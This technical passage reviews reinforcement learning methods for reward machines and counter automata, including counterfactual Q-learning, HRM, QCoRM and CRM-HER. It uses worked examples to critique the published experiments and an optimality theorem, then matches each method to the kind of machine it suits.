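The letter grid is the main example in the CRA papers, and it does not meet the condition, because the chance of finding B depends on the count. If N is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, as in Bester's thesis, an agent that goes straight through the task enters the A cell three times on average and finds B on one of those visits. CQL applies every visit to every count, so it learns the same chance of B for all of them:

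| Earlier visits to A | True chance of finding B | Chance that CQL learns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/3 |

The agents in the experiments learned the task anyway, because the wrong values don't change the best action. In u₀, the only way to make progress is to keep visiting the A cell until B appears, as long as B has any chance of appearing.

This no longer holds after a small change to the task, in which the machine gives a reward of 1 as soon as B appears and the agent stands between the A cell and an exit worth 0.8. After three visits, the agent should enter the A cell, because B is certain to appear. But with the learned probability of 1/3 and γ = 0.9, CQL estimates the value of entering as only 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.9² × 0.8, or about 0.77, because after a visit without B the agent would do best to step back and take the exit. The agent therefore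 takes the exit immediately.

The distribution of N also matters. If A has the same chance of turning into B after every visit, as in the experiments by Varricchione and colleagues, the number of earlier visits does not help predict the next one, provided there has been at least one. The condition then fails only for the first visit and for visits after B has appeared.

CQL's loop also looks up edges that are missing from the machine's table. In a real episode, B never appears while the counter is at zero, and A never appears in u₁, so the published letter machine has no edge for B at counter zero or for A in u₁ with the counter above zero. These lookups will stop a program that treats missing edges as errors, but not one that ignores them.

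The office task has the same flaw, since the first counter gives information about whether the mail room is empty.

### What the CRA experiments compared

Bester and colleagues compared CQL against CRM, with and without shaping rewards, on a longer version of the letter task, A^N B C D^N. They measured how many environment steps each method needed to learn a policy that solved the task, over 40 independent trials. CQL needed fewer steps, and they attribute this to the CRA's ability to express the task directly.

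The baselines used a separate reward machine for each value of N, and each machine needed its own policy. The CRA agent trained one policy for all values of N. An agent that has learned the task for N = 2 already knows where the letters are and how to walk between them, but the baselines had to learn this again for N = 3. Part of the gain, perhaps most of it, may therefore come from sharing one policy rather than from the counter. The baselines did have one advantage, since choosing the right machine reveals N in advance.

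Two fairer baselines were available. One was QRM, which can train a whole list of machines from the same steps, so an agent could have learned the tasks for all values of N at once. The other was CRM with the CRA unfolded into a single finite machine, which needs only 32 states for N up to 10. If this machine gives the same rewards and the loop covers the same configurations, CRM makes exactly the same updates with it as CQL does with the counters, so CRM should need the same number of samples and the same amount of arithmetic.

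The second experiment used the office task with mail and coffee. Bester and colleagues report that CQL converged significantly faster than CRM in all cases, based on 5 trials. Bester's thesis contains a similar comparison with one to three items of mail and 100 runs per method, each of 100,000 steps. CQL and CRM performed almost identically there, as they did on the letter task A^N B C^N.

The thesis result is more convincing because it comes from 20 times as many runs and agrees with the thesis's proof that the two methods learn from equivalent experience. The 2023 paper does not explain why CRM was slower in its version. The two methods may have used different bounds or slightly different tasks, or the gap may be partly chance.

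Both methods clearly beat plain Q-learning in the thesis, by a larger margin in the office than in the letter grid. These experiments are good evidence that counterfactual experience helps, but they provide no evidence that an agent learns faster from counters than from an unfolded machine.

### Deciding whether the updates are safe

Before switching on counterfactual updates, a designer can go through the following questions:

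1. **Is the learner off-policy?** Q-learning and DQN are. On-policy methods, which learn only from the actions of the policy they are improving, cannot use this experience without a correction. The thesis suggests importance sampling, which reweights the examples, but leaves it to future work.
2. **Does anything in the environment run out, disappear or change after a number of visits?** If so, the environment state must show it.
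3. **Does the label depend only on the visible step?** "The agent is at the station" usually does. "The agent has picked up a box" does not if it also depends on whether the agent's hands are full.
4. **Does the machine have a row for every combination of state, label and zero test?** This includes combinations that never occur in a real episode.
5. **Is the loop affordable?** The number to check is |U| · (Γ + 1)ᵏ, or the number of cached values times |U|.

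The designer can also use recorded data to investigate the second and third questions. The program logs s, a, s′, the label and the real configuration for several thousand steps of plain Q-learning. For each pair of s and a, it compares how often each outcome followed in different configurations. In the letter grid, the share of B's on entering the A cell would be near 0, 33, 50 and 100% for the four counts. In a deterministic environment, two different outcomes for the same s and a prove that the condition fails.

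If the environment state lacks information that the counterfactual updates need, the obvious fix is to add it. This makes the updates correct but can remove most of their benefit. Once the state shows which boxes are left and what the agent is carrying, it almost determines the machine state. Most of the other configurations in the loop could never occur with that environment state, so updating them doesn't help the agent learn.

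Restricting the updates is often better. In the letter grid, only steps into the cell with the changing letter can produce unfair samples, so the program can update only the real configuration on those steps and run the full loop on all others. The same approach works for the mail room, and for box delivery if the program applies it to every cell that held a box at the start. Every update is then a fair sample, and the agent keeps most of the extra experience because most of its steps are into other cells.

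## Learning when the machine has too many configurations

When a task goes through tens of thousands of configurations, counterfactual Q-learning requires a lot of computation even with a cache. The designer can then split the task into subtasks that many configurations share, replace the Q-table with a neural network, relabel past episodes so that the agent also learns from failures, or combine these methods.

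### One option per machine transition

Toro Icarte and colleagues split the task along the machine's transitions in a method called hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines (HRM). The method uses options, which are small policies, each with a set of states where it can start and a rule for when it ends.

HRM creates one option for each pair of machine states u and v that a transition connects. The option starts in u and ends as soon as the machine leaves u. The machine state doesn't change while the option runs, so the option's policy needs only the environment state. The option learns from the machine's usual reward, plus a bonus if the machine moves to v and a penalty if it moves to any other state. Counterfactual experience lets every environment step train all the options.

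A high-level policy chooses among the options that start in the current machine state. If the chosen option runs for t steps, collects a discounted reward G and ends in ⟨s′, u′⟩, the target for that choice is

G + γᵗ max q(s′, u′, v′)

where the maximum is over the options v′ available in u′. For a task with coffee and mail in either order and then the office, the high-level policy can learn to fetch whichever is better to fetch first from the agent's current position.

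### When the nearest subgoal is the wrong one

An option's policy aims to complete its own transition as soon as possible, whatever comes afterwards. Suppose an agent has to bring coffee to an office, and there are two coffee machines. With γ = 0.9, a bonus of 1 for getting coffee and a reward of 1 for delivering it, the two routes compare as follows:

| Coffee machine | Steps to coffee | Steps from there to the office | Value to the "get coffee" option | Return for the whole task |
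|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 3 | 12 | 0.81 | 0.23 |
| Far | 5 | 4 | 0.66 | 0.43 |

The option goes to the near machine, and the agent takes 15 steps instead of 9. A larger bonus doesn't help, because it scales both option values equally. The high-level policy can't correct the mistake either, since "get coffee" is the only useful option it has. The hierarchical learner failed in the same way on the 2024 grid maps.

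The designer can fix this example by giving each coffee machine its own proposition. The high-level policy then has two options and can compare 0.23 with 0.43, but the reward machine becomes larger.

Recent theory describes what such a learner can achieve. In *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options*, Saha, Deb and colleagues (2026) prove that their algorithms converge to the best policy among those that choose between the given options. They add that this policy can be optimal among all policies only if each option is optimal for its subtask. In the coffee example, the option is optimal for its subtask but the route is still too long, so meeting this condition is not enough.

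Their work also gives the first bounds on how fast such learning converges when the goal is the average reward per step. After k iterations, the mean squared error is roughly proportional to 1/k. They report that the bound grows linearly with the number of machine states if the agent updates its values only when an option ends, and logarithmically if it updates after every action. But the bound depends on how many steps the update looks ahead and how strongly it shrinks errors, and both can get worse as the machine grows. Each iteration updates every state and option together, so the result does not directly apply to an agent that learns from one continuous run.

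### Options for counters and stacks

HRM needs to be modified to suit a counting machine. In the letter task, seeing an A raises the counter but leaves the machine in u₀, so an option that ends only when the machine state changes would continue past every A. A designer could instead end an option whenever the configuration changes, and share it across counter values. Two low-level policies, "enter the cell with the A" and "enter the C cell", would then work for every N, and only the high-level policy would need the count.

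The closest tested design is Varricchione and colleagues' hierarchical learner, whose options observe only the top of the stack. When their agents trained and tested on eight deliveries in a 20 × 20 grid, the hierarchical agents generally needed fewer episodes than the plain Q-learning agents. Among the plain Q-learning agents, only the one that observed just the top of the stack learned to complete the task consistently.

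Another approach puts the hierarchy into the machine. In *Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (2022), one machine can call another as a subroutine, and the agent learns options for both calls and single transitions. An equivalent flat machine, which has no calls, can have exponentially more states as the number of levels grows. Learning a hierarchy from experience can take a few seconds, while learning the equivalent flat machine is often infeasible.

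### Agenda and coupled machines

When subtasks can come in any order, the number of machine states grows quickly, and HRM needs an option for each transition between them. Levina and colleagues (2025) reduce this number in two stages, starting from the numeric machine that counts down the remaining boxes.

The first stage is the agenda machine, which merges states with the same label ⟨d, T, x⟩ (depth, remaining subtasks and current objective). The second stage is the coupled machine, which splits any state that offers a choice of subtasks into one state per choice. For two boxes and a station s, the states are:

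| Situation | Agenda state | Coupled states |
|---|---|---|
| Both boxes left | ⟨0, {1, 2}, {1, 2}⟩ | ⟨0, {1, 2}, 1⟩ and ⟨0, {1, 2}, 2⟩ |
| Carrying box 1 | ⟨1, {2}, s⟩ | the same |
| Carrying box 2 | ⟨1, {1}, s⟩ | the same |
| Looking for box 2 | ⟨2, {2}, {2}⟩ | ⟨2, {2}, 2⟩ |
| Looking for box 1 | ⟨2, {1}, {1}⟩ | ⟨2, {1}, 1⟩ |
| Carrying the last box | ⟨3, {}, s⟩ | the same |

At the start, the agent counts as being in both coupled states at once, and it leaves them when it picks up either box.

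The coupled machine is larger than the agenda machine. With eight boxes it has 1,279 working states, compared with 510. It is useful because every coupled state has exactly one objective, and there are only nine objectives: eight boxes and the station. States with the same objective can share a Q-function. On a 10 × 10 grid with four actions, the learners would need these tables:

| Learner | Q-functions for acting in the grid | Entries |
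|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual Q-learning, agenda machine | 510 | 204,000 |
| HRM, one option per transition of the agenda machine | 1,279 | 511,600 |
| Shared Q-functions, coupled machine | 9 | 3,600 |

### How QCoRM works

Levina and colleagues call their algorithm for coupled machines QCoRM. It has a low-level Q-function for each objective and, for each machine state u, an estimate η(u) of the number of steps from there to the end of the task. An episode runs as follows:

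1. When there is a choice of subtasks, the agent usually picks the one with the lowest η. In the paper's example with two boxes, η is 12 for box 1 and 10 for box 2, so the agent goes for box 2. With some probability it explores another transition instead.
2. The agent follows the low-level policy for that subtask. After each step it updates the Q-functions of all the subtasks it could currently complete, not only the one it chose.
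3. At the end of the episode, the program moves η(u) towards the actual number of remaining steps for every machine state the agent visited.
4. If the agent was following its best high-level choices, the program also replays the steps that completed subtasks, with a final reward that depends on the length of the episode.

Once the agent collects a box, the program stops updating that box's Q-function for the rest of the episode. This keeps boxes that disappear from producing the false experience that spoils counterfactual updates.

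The final reward is meant to prevent the mistake with the two coffee machines. Let k be the number of steps the subtask took and K the length of the episode. Let k* be the subtask's duration in the best known solution and K* the length of that solution. The program computes

δ = max(k* − k, K − K*)

If all intermediate rewards are 0, it gives the full reward R when δ = 0 and γ^(δ+1) R otherwise. (Negative intermediate rewards add a further term.) The agent therefore earns less when it finishes a subtask sooner than the best solution does, and for any subtask in an episode that was too long.

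In the coffee example, k* is 5 and K* is 9. For the near machine, δ is max(2, 6) = 6, so the reward falls from 1 to 0.9⁷, or 0.48. The near machine's value at the start is 0.81 × 0.48 = 0.39, compared with 0.66 for the far machine. The option now goes to the far machine.

### The optimality theorem

Levina and colleagues state that this final reward preserves the global optimality guarantee of tabular Q-learning for any subtask. The theorem assumes that intermediate rewards are never positive and γ is below 1.

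The proof has two parts. The first assumes that k* and K* are correct and fixed. It compares the fastest policy for a subtask with the policy that is best for the whole task, and shows that the final reward makes the latter more valuable, as in the coffee example. The second part argues that the estimates become correct. K* can only decrease and has a lower limit, and for fixed estimates the low-level Q-values converge by Watkins and Dayan's 1992 proof.

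The theorem is false as stated, because QCoRM shares one low-level policy between different stages of the task. The following counterexample is not from the paper. An agent in a corridor starts in office X and has to bring coffee to offices X and Y. One coffee machine is one step left of X, another is two steps right of X, and Y is four steps right of X.

The best solution takes 6 steps. The agent goes left for coffee and back to X, which takes 2, then goes right for coffee and on to Y, which takes 4. But both times it leaves X, its cell is X and its objective is "get coffee", so the low-level policy has a single entry for both. If the agent always goes left, the episode takes 2 + 6 = 8 steps, and if it always goes right, it takes 4 + 4 = 8. No final reward can fix this. Counterfactual Q-learning on the agenda machine can find the 6-step solution because it has a separate entry for each agenda.

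The theorem must therefore also assume that, in each cell, the best way to do a subtask does not depend on what else remains. Including which offices still need coffee in the environment state would also solve the problem, but it would make the table large again.

The convergence argument also has gaps. The Watkins and Dayan proof requires a reward whose distribution depends only on the state and action and does not change over time. In QCoRM, the reward for getting coffee depends on how long the rest of the episode took, which changes while the agent is still learning the other subtasks. Fixing k* and K* doesn't remove this dependence.

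K* may never reach the lowest possible value, even though it only falls, because the agent has to keep finding shorter episodes by exploring. On a slippery floor, K* can instead end up too low. The program updates it only after episodes at least as short as the current estimate, so K* drifts towards the length of the luckiest episode, and even a perfectly good policy usually earns less than the full reward.

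### The 2025 experiments

Levina and colleagues tested QCoRM in two grid environments and two continuous ones. They ran each algorithm with 10 random seeds, for at most a million steps or 40 hours, and reported the median. The agent always started in the same position, which suits QCoRM because η depends on the machine state, not the agent's position.

The baselines included the three earlier methods for reward machines (QRM, CRM and HRM), each with Boolean and agenda machines. Another baseline, DiRL, trains a policy for each edge of a graph of subtasks and then searches for the best path through the graph.

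| Environment | Task | QCoRM | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Bring 2 to 8 boxes to a station | Optimal with 2 and 8 boxes | HRM was fastest with 2 boxes but failed with 8; CRM was slower than QCoRM |
| Office | Bring coffee to 2 to 6 offices | Ahead of CRM | HRM settled on worse routes; DiRL learned with 3 offices and failed with 6 |
| Water | Touch 2 to 5 moving balls of given colours | Fastest | CRM came next; HRM and DiRL settled on worse solutions |
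| HalfCheetah | Move a two-legged robot to 3 or 4 positions | Slower start with 3; the only method to succeed with 4 | CRM started faster with 3 positions; QRM and DiRL failed on both tasks |

Only the unmerged Boolean machines ran out of memory beyond five boxes, so it is fairer to compare QCoRM with CRM on the agenda machine.

The results for HRM fit the coffee example. The office map has more than one coffee machine, so the choice of coffee machine can affect the whole route. Each box, however, is in one cell, so the fastest way to a chosen box is also the best way, and HRM did well with two boxes. It probably failed with eight because of the number of options.

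QCoRM starts slowly on HalfCheetah because it delays updates for the steps that complete a subtask until the episode ends. This does little harm when all other rewards are 0, but the robot receives a small penalty for its movements at every step, so penalties dominate early learning.

An ablation (a test with one component removed) replaced the final reward with a constant 1 for each completed subtask. In Water, the agent then settled on worse solutions, because the best way to hit one ball depends on the next. For example, the agent may have to slow down before the first ball to be well placed for the second. In HalfCheetah, the robot ran to the leftmost position without braking and lost time turning round. This is good evidence that the final reward helps in practice. It doesn't support the theorem, because the theorem covers only learning with tables and the agents in these two environments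 use neural networks.

All of these tasks count down a known set of at most eight subtasks, so none of them tests unbounded counting. An agenda has to list every subtask in advance, so a coupled machine can't represent "as many parcels as you collected" without a limit. The experiments show that sharing subtask policies makes a large finite machine easier to learn, but they don't test whether the same sharing works for a CRA with a high count. The two low-level policies for the letter task suggest that it could.

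### Replacing the table with a network

A neural network can estimate Q-values for configurations the agent has never visited. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe two methods, QRM and CRM. QRM trains a separate network for each machine state, while CRM trains one network that takes the machine state as part of its input. The two methods make identical updates when Q-values are stored in tables. With networks, CRM did slightly better in their experiments, and it is also simpler to program. A counting machine has too many configurations to train a network for each, so the counters have to be inputs.

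Replacing the Q-table with a neural network avoids storing a large table, but methods that loop over every machine configuration to generate counterfactual experience must still do so. In the continuous environments of Levina and colleagues, QRM's running time hardly changed as tasks grew, because the size of its networks did not depend on the task. The running times of CRM and HRM grew exponentially, since they generate experience for every machine state. QCoRM's running time grew linearly with the number of subtasks. A designer who combines a network with a large counter should therefore sample a few counterfactual configurations per step instead of looping over all of them. The convergence guarantee for tabular Q-learning does not apply in any of these cases.

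### Temporal logic with arithmetic conditions

The third choice, relabelling, needs a goal that a program can change after the fact. *Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Lasca and colleagues, 2026) gets such goals from a logical formula, which also means the designer doesn't have to draw the machine.

They start from linear temporal logic over finite traces, which describes sequences of events. In this logic, F φ means that φ holds now or at some later step, and X φ means that φ holds at the next step. Ordinary versions use only true-or-false propositions. The extended logic, LTLfMT, also permits conditions from a mathematical theory such as arithmetic over the real numbers. "Drive to the checkpoint, then to the goal" becomes

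F( (x + 0.2)² + (y + 0.08)² < 0.03² ∧ X F( (x − a)² + (y − b)² < 0.03² ) )

where x and y are the car's coordinates and (a, b) is the goal.

In the full logic, no algorithm can decide for every formula whether some sequence satisfies it. Olivieri and colleagues therefore remove the lookahead operators, which relate a variable's value at one step to its value at the next. Their fragment keeps the temporal operators and the arithmetic, and it is decidable as long as the conditions are decidable. Conditions in real arithmetic are, even with "for all" and "there exists".

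Because of this restriction, the fragment can't express a numeric condition like "the battery has fallen since the last step", which compares two steps, unless the environment state also contains the previous battery level.

A program turns the formula into a reward machine in three steps:

1. It replaces each arithmetic condition with a letter. The example becomes F(P ∧ X F Q).
2. It translates this ordinary formula into a finite automaton. The automaton waits for P, then for a later Q, and then accepts.
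3. During training, a solver checks which conditions are true at each step and passes the corresponding letters to the automaton.

The solver replaces a handwritten labelling function. For conditions like the ones above, it only inserts the current coordinates and compares two numbers, so the practical gain is that the designer writes one formula instead of code and an automaton. The result is still a finite machine, so it cannot count without limit.

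### Learning from failed episodes

These machines give a reward only when the agent completes the whole task, which may never happen by chance. Hindsight Experience Replay (HER) lets the agent learn from failed episodes by changing their goals. If a car misses its parking space, HER stores a copy of the episode with the place where the car stopped as the goal. The copy contains a success, and a network that takes the goal as an input can apply what it learns to the real goal.

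Olivieri and colleagues define the goal as the automaton state just before acceptance, paired with an environment state that triggers the last transition.

CRM-HER combines hindsight experience replay (HER) with counterfactual experience. Suppose a car must pass a checkpoint partway through its task but never finds it. HER alone can teach the car only how to reach places before it has visited the checkpoint. Counterfactual experience adds copies of the same drive in which the car has already passed the checkpoint, and relabelling these copies teaches it the last part of the task. For an automaton with |Q| states, CRM-HER adds 2|Q| artificial experiences for each real one.

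They tested four tasks with a simulated car in an empty car park. The extended version of *Do It for HER* (2026) gives the formulas:

| Task | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| task_1 | Pass one checkpoint, then reach a position |
| task_2 | Pass two checkpoints in any order, then reach a position |
| parking_1 | Pass one checkpoint, then park in a given space |
| parking_2 | Pass two checkpoints in any order, then park |

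Parking adds a condition on the car's direction, but the formula gives direction so little weight that a car in exactly the right position can be about 33 degrees off and still count as parked.

Every method used DDPG, a learning algorithm for continuous actions, and had 20 runs per task. Plain DDPG failed completely on both parking tasks. CRM did about as well as the best methods on the first two tasks but fell behind on parking_1, where the goal is hard to find. HER alone had mixed results. CRM-HER was best or close to best on every task.

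Olivieri and colleagues write that CRM-HER was the only method to learn parking_2. In the same discussion, they list parking_2 among the tasks on which HER alone performed well, so one of the two statements must be wrong.

The extended version adds three robot arm tasks. The arm has to move its hand to the left and then to a target, and two of the tasks also include a stop near its base. No method was clearly best on these tasks, although CRM-HER learned faster on the first two.

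These experiments support relabelling as a remedy for rare rewards. They provide little evidence about large machines, because the automaton for parking_2 needs only five states. With thousands of configurations, making 2|Q| copies of each experience would take as much computation as the full counterfactual loop.

### Matching the method to the machine

| Method | Machines it suits | Conditions |
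|---|---|---|
| Q-learning on the product | Any machine with few reachable configurations | Also works when the configuration supplies information that the environment hides |
| Counterfactual Q-learning (CRM, CQL) | Finite machines, and CRAs with low counts | The outcome of a step must not depend on the configuration |
| Options over transitions (HRM) | Finite machines with few transitions | Each subtask ends in one place, or a good solution is enough |
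| Options with a high-level view of the stack | Pushdown reward machines | The top symbols are enough to carry out each subtask |
| QCoRM | Coupled machines for a known set of subtasks in any order | The best way to do a subtask does not depend on what remains; the start is fixed |
| One network with the configuration as input | CRAs with high counts, and continuous environments | The designer can do without a convergence guarantee; counts stay near those in training |
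| CRM-HER | Small finite machines from temporal logic with arithmetic | Rewards are rare, and target values can describe the goal |
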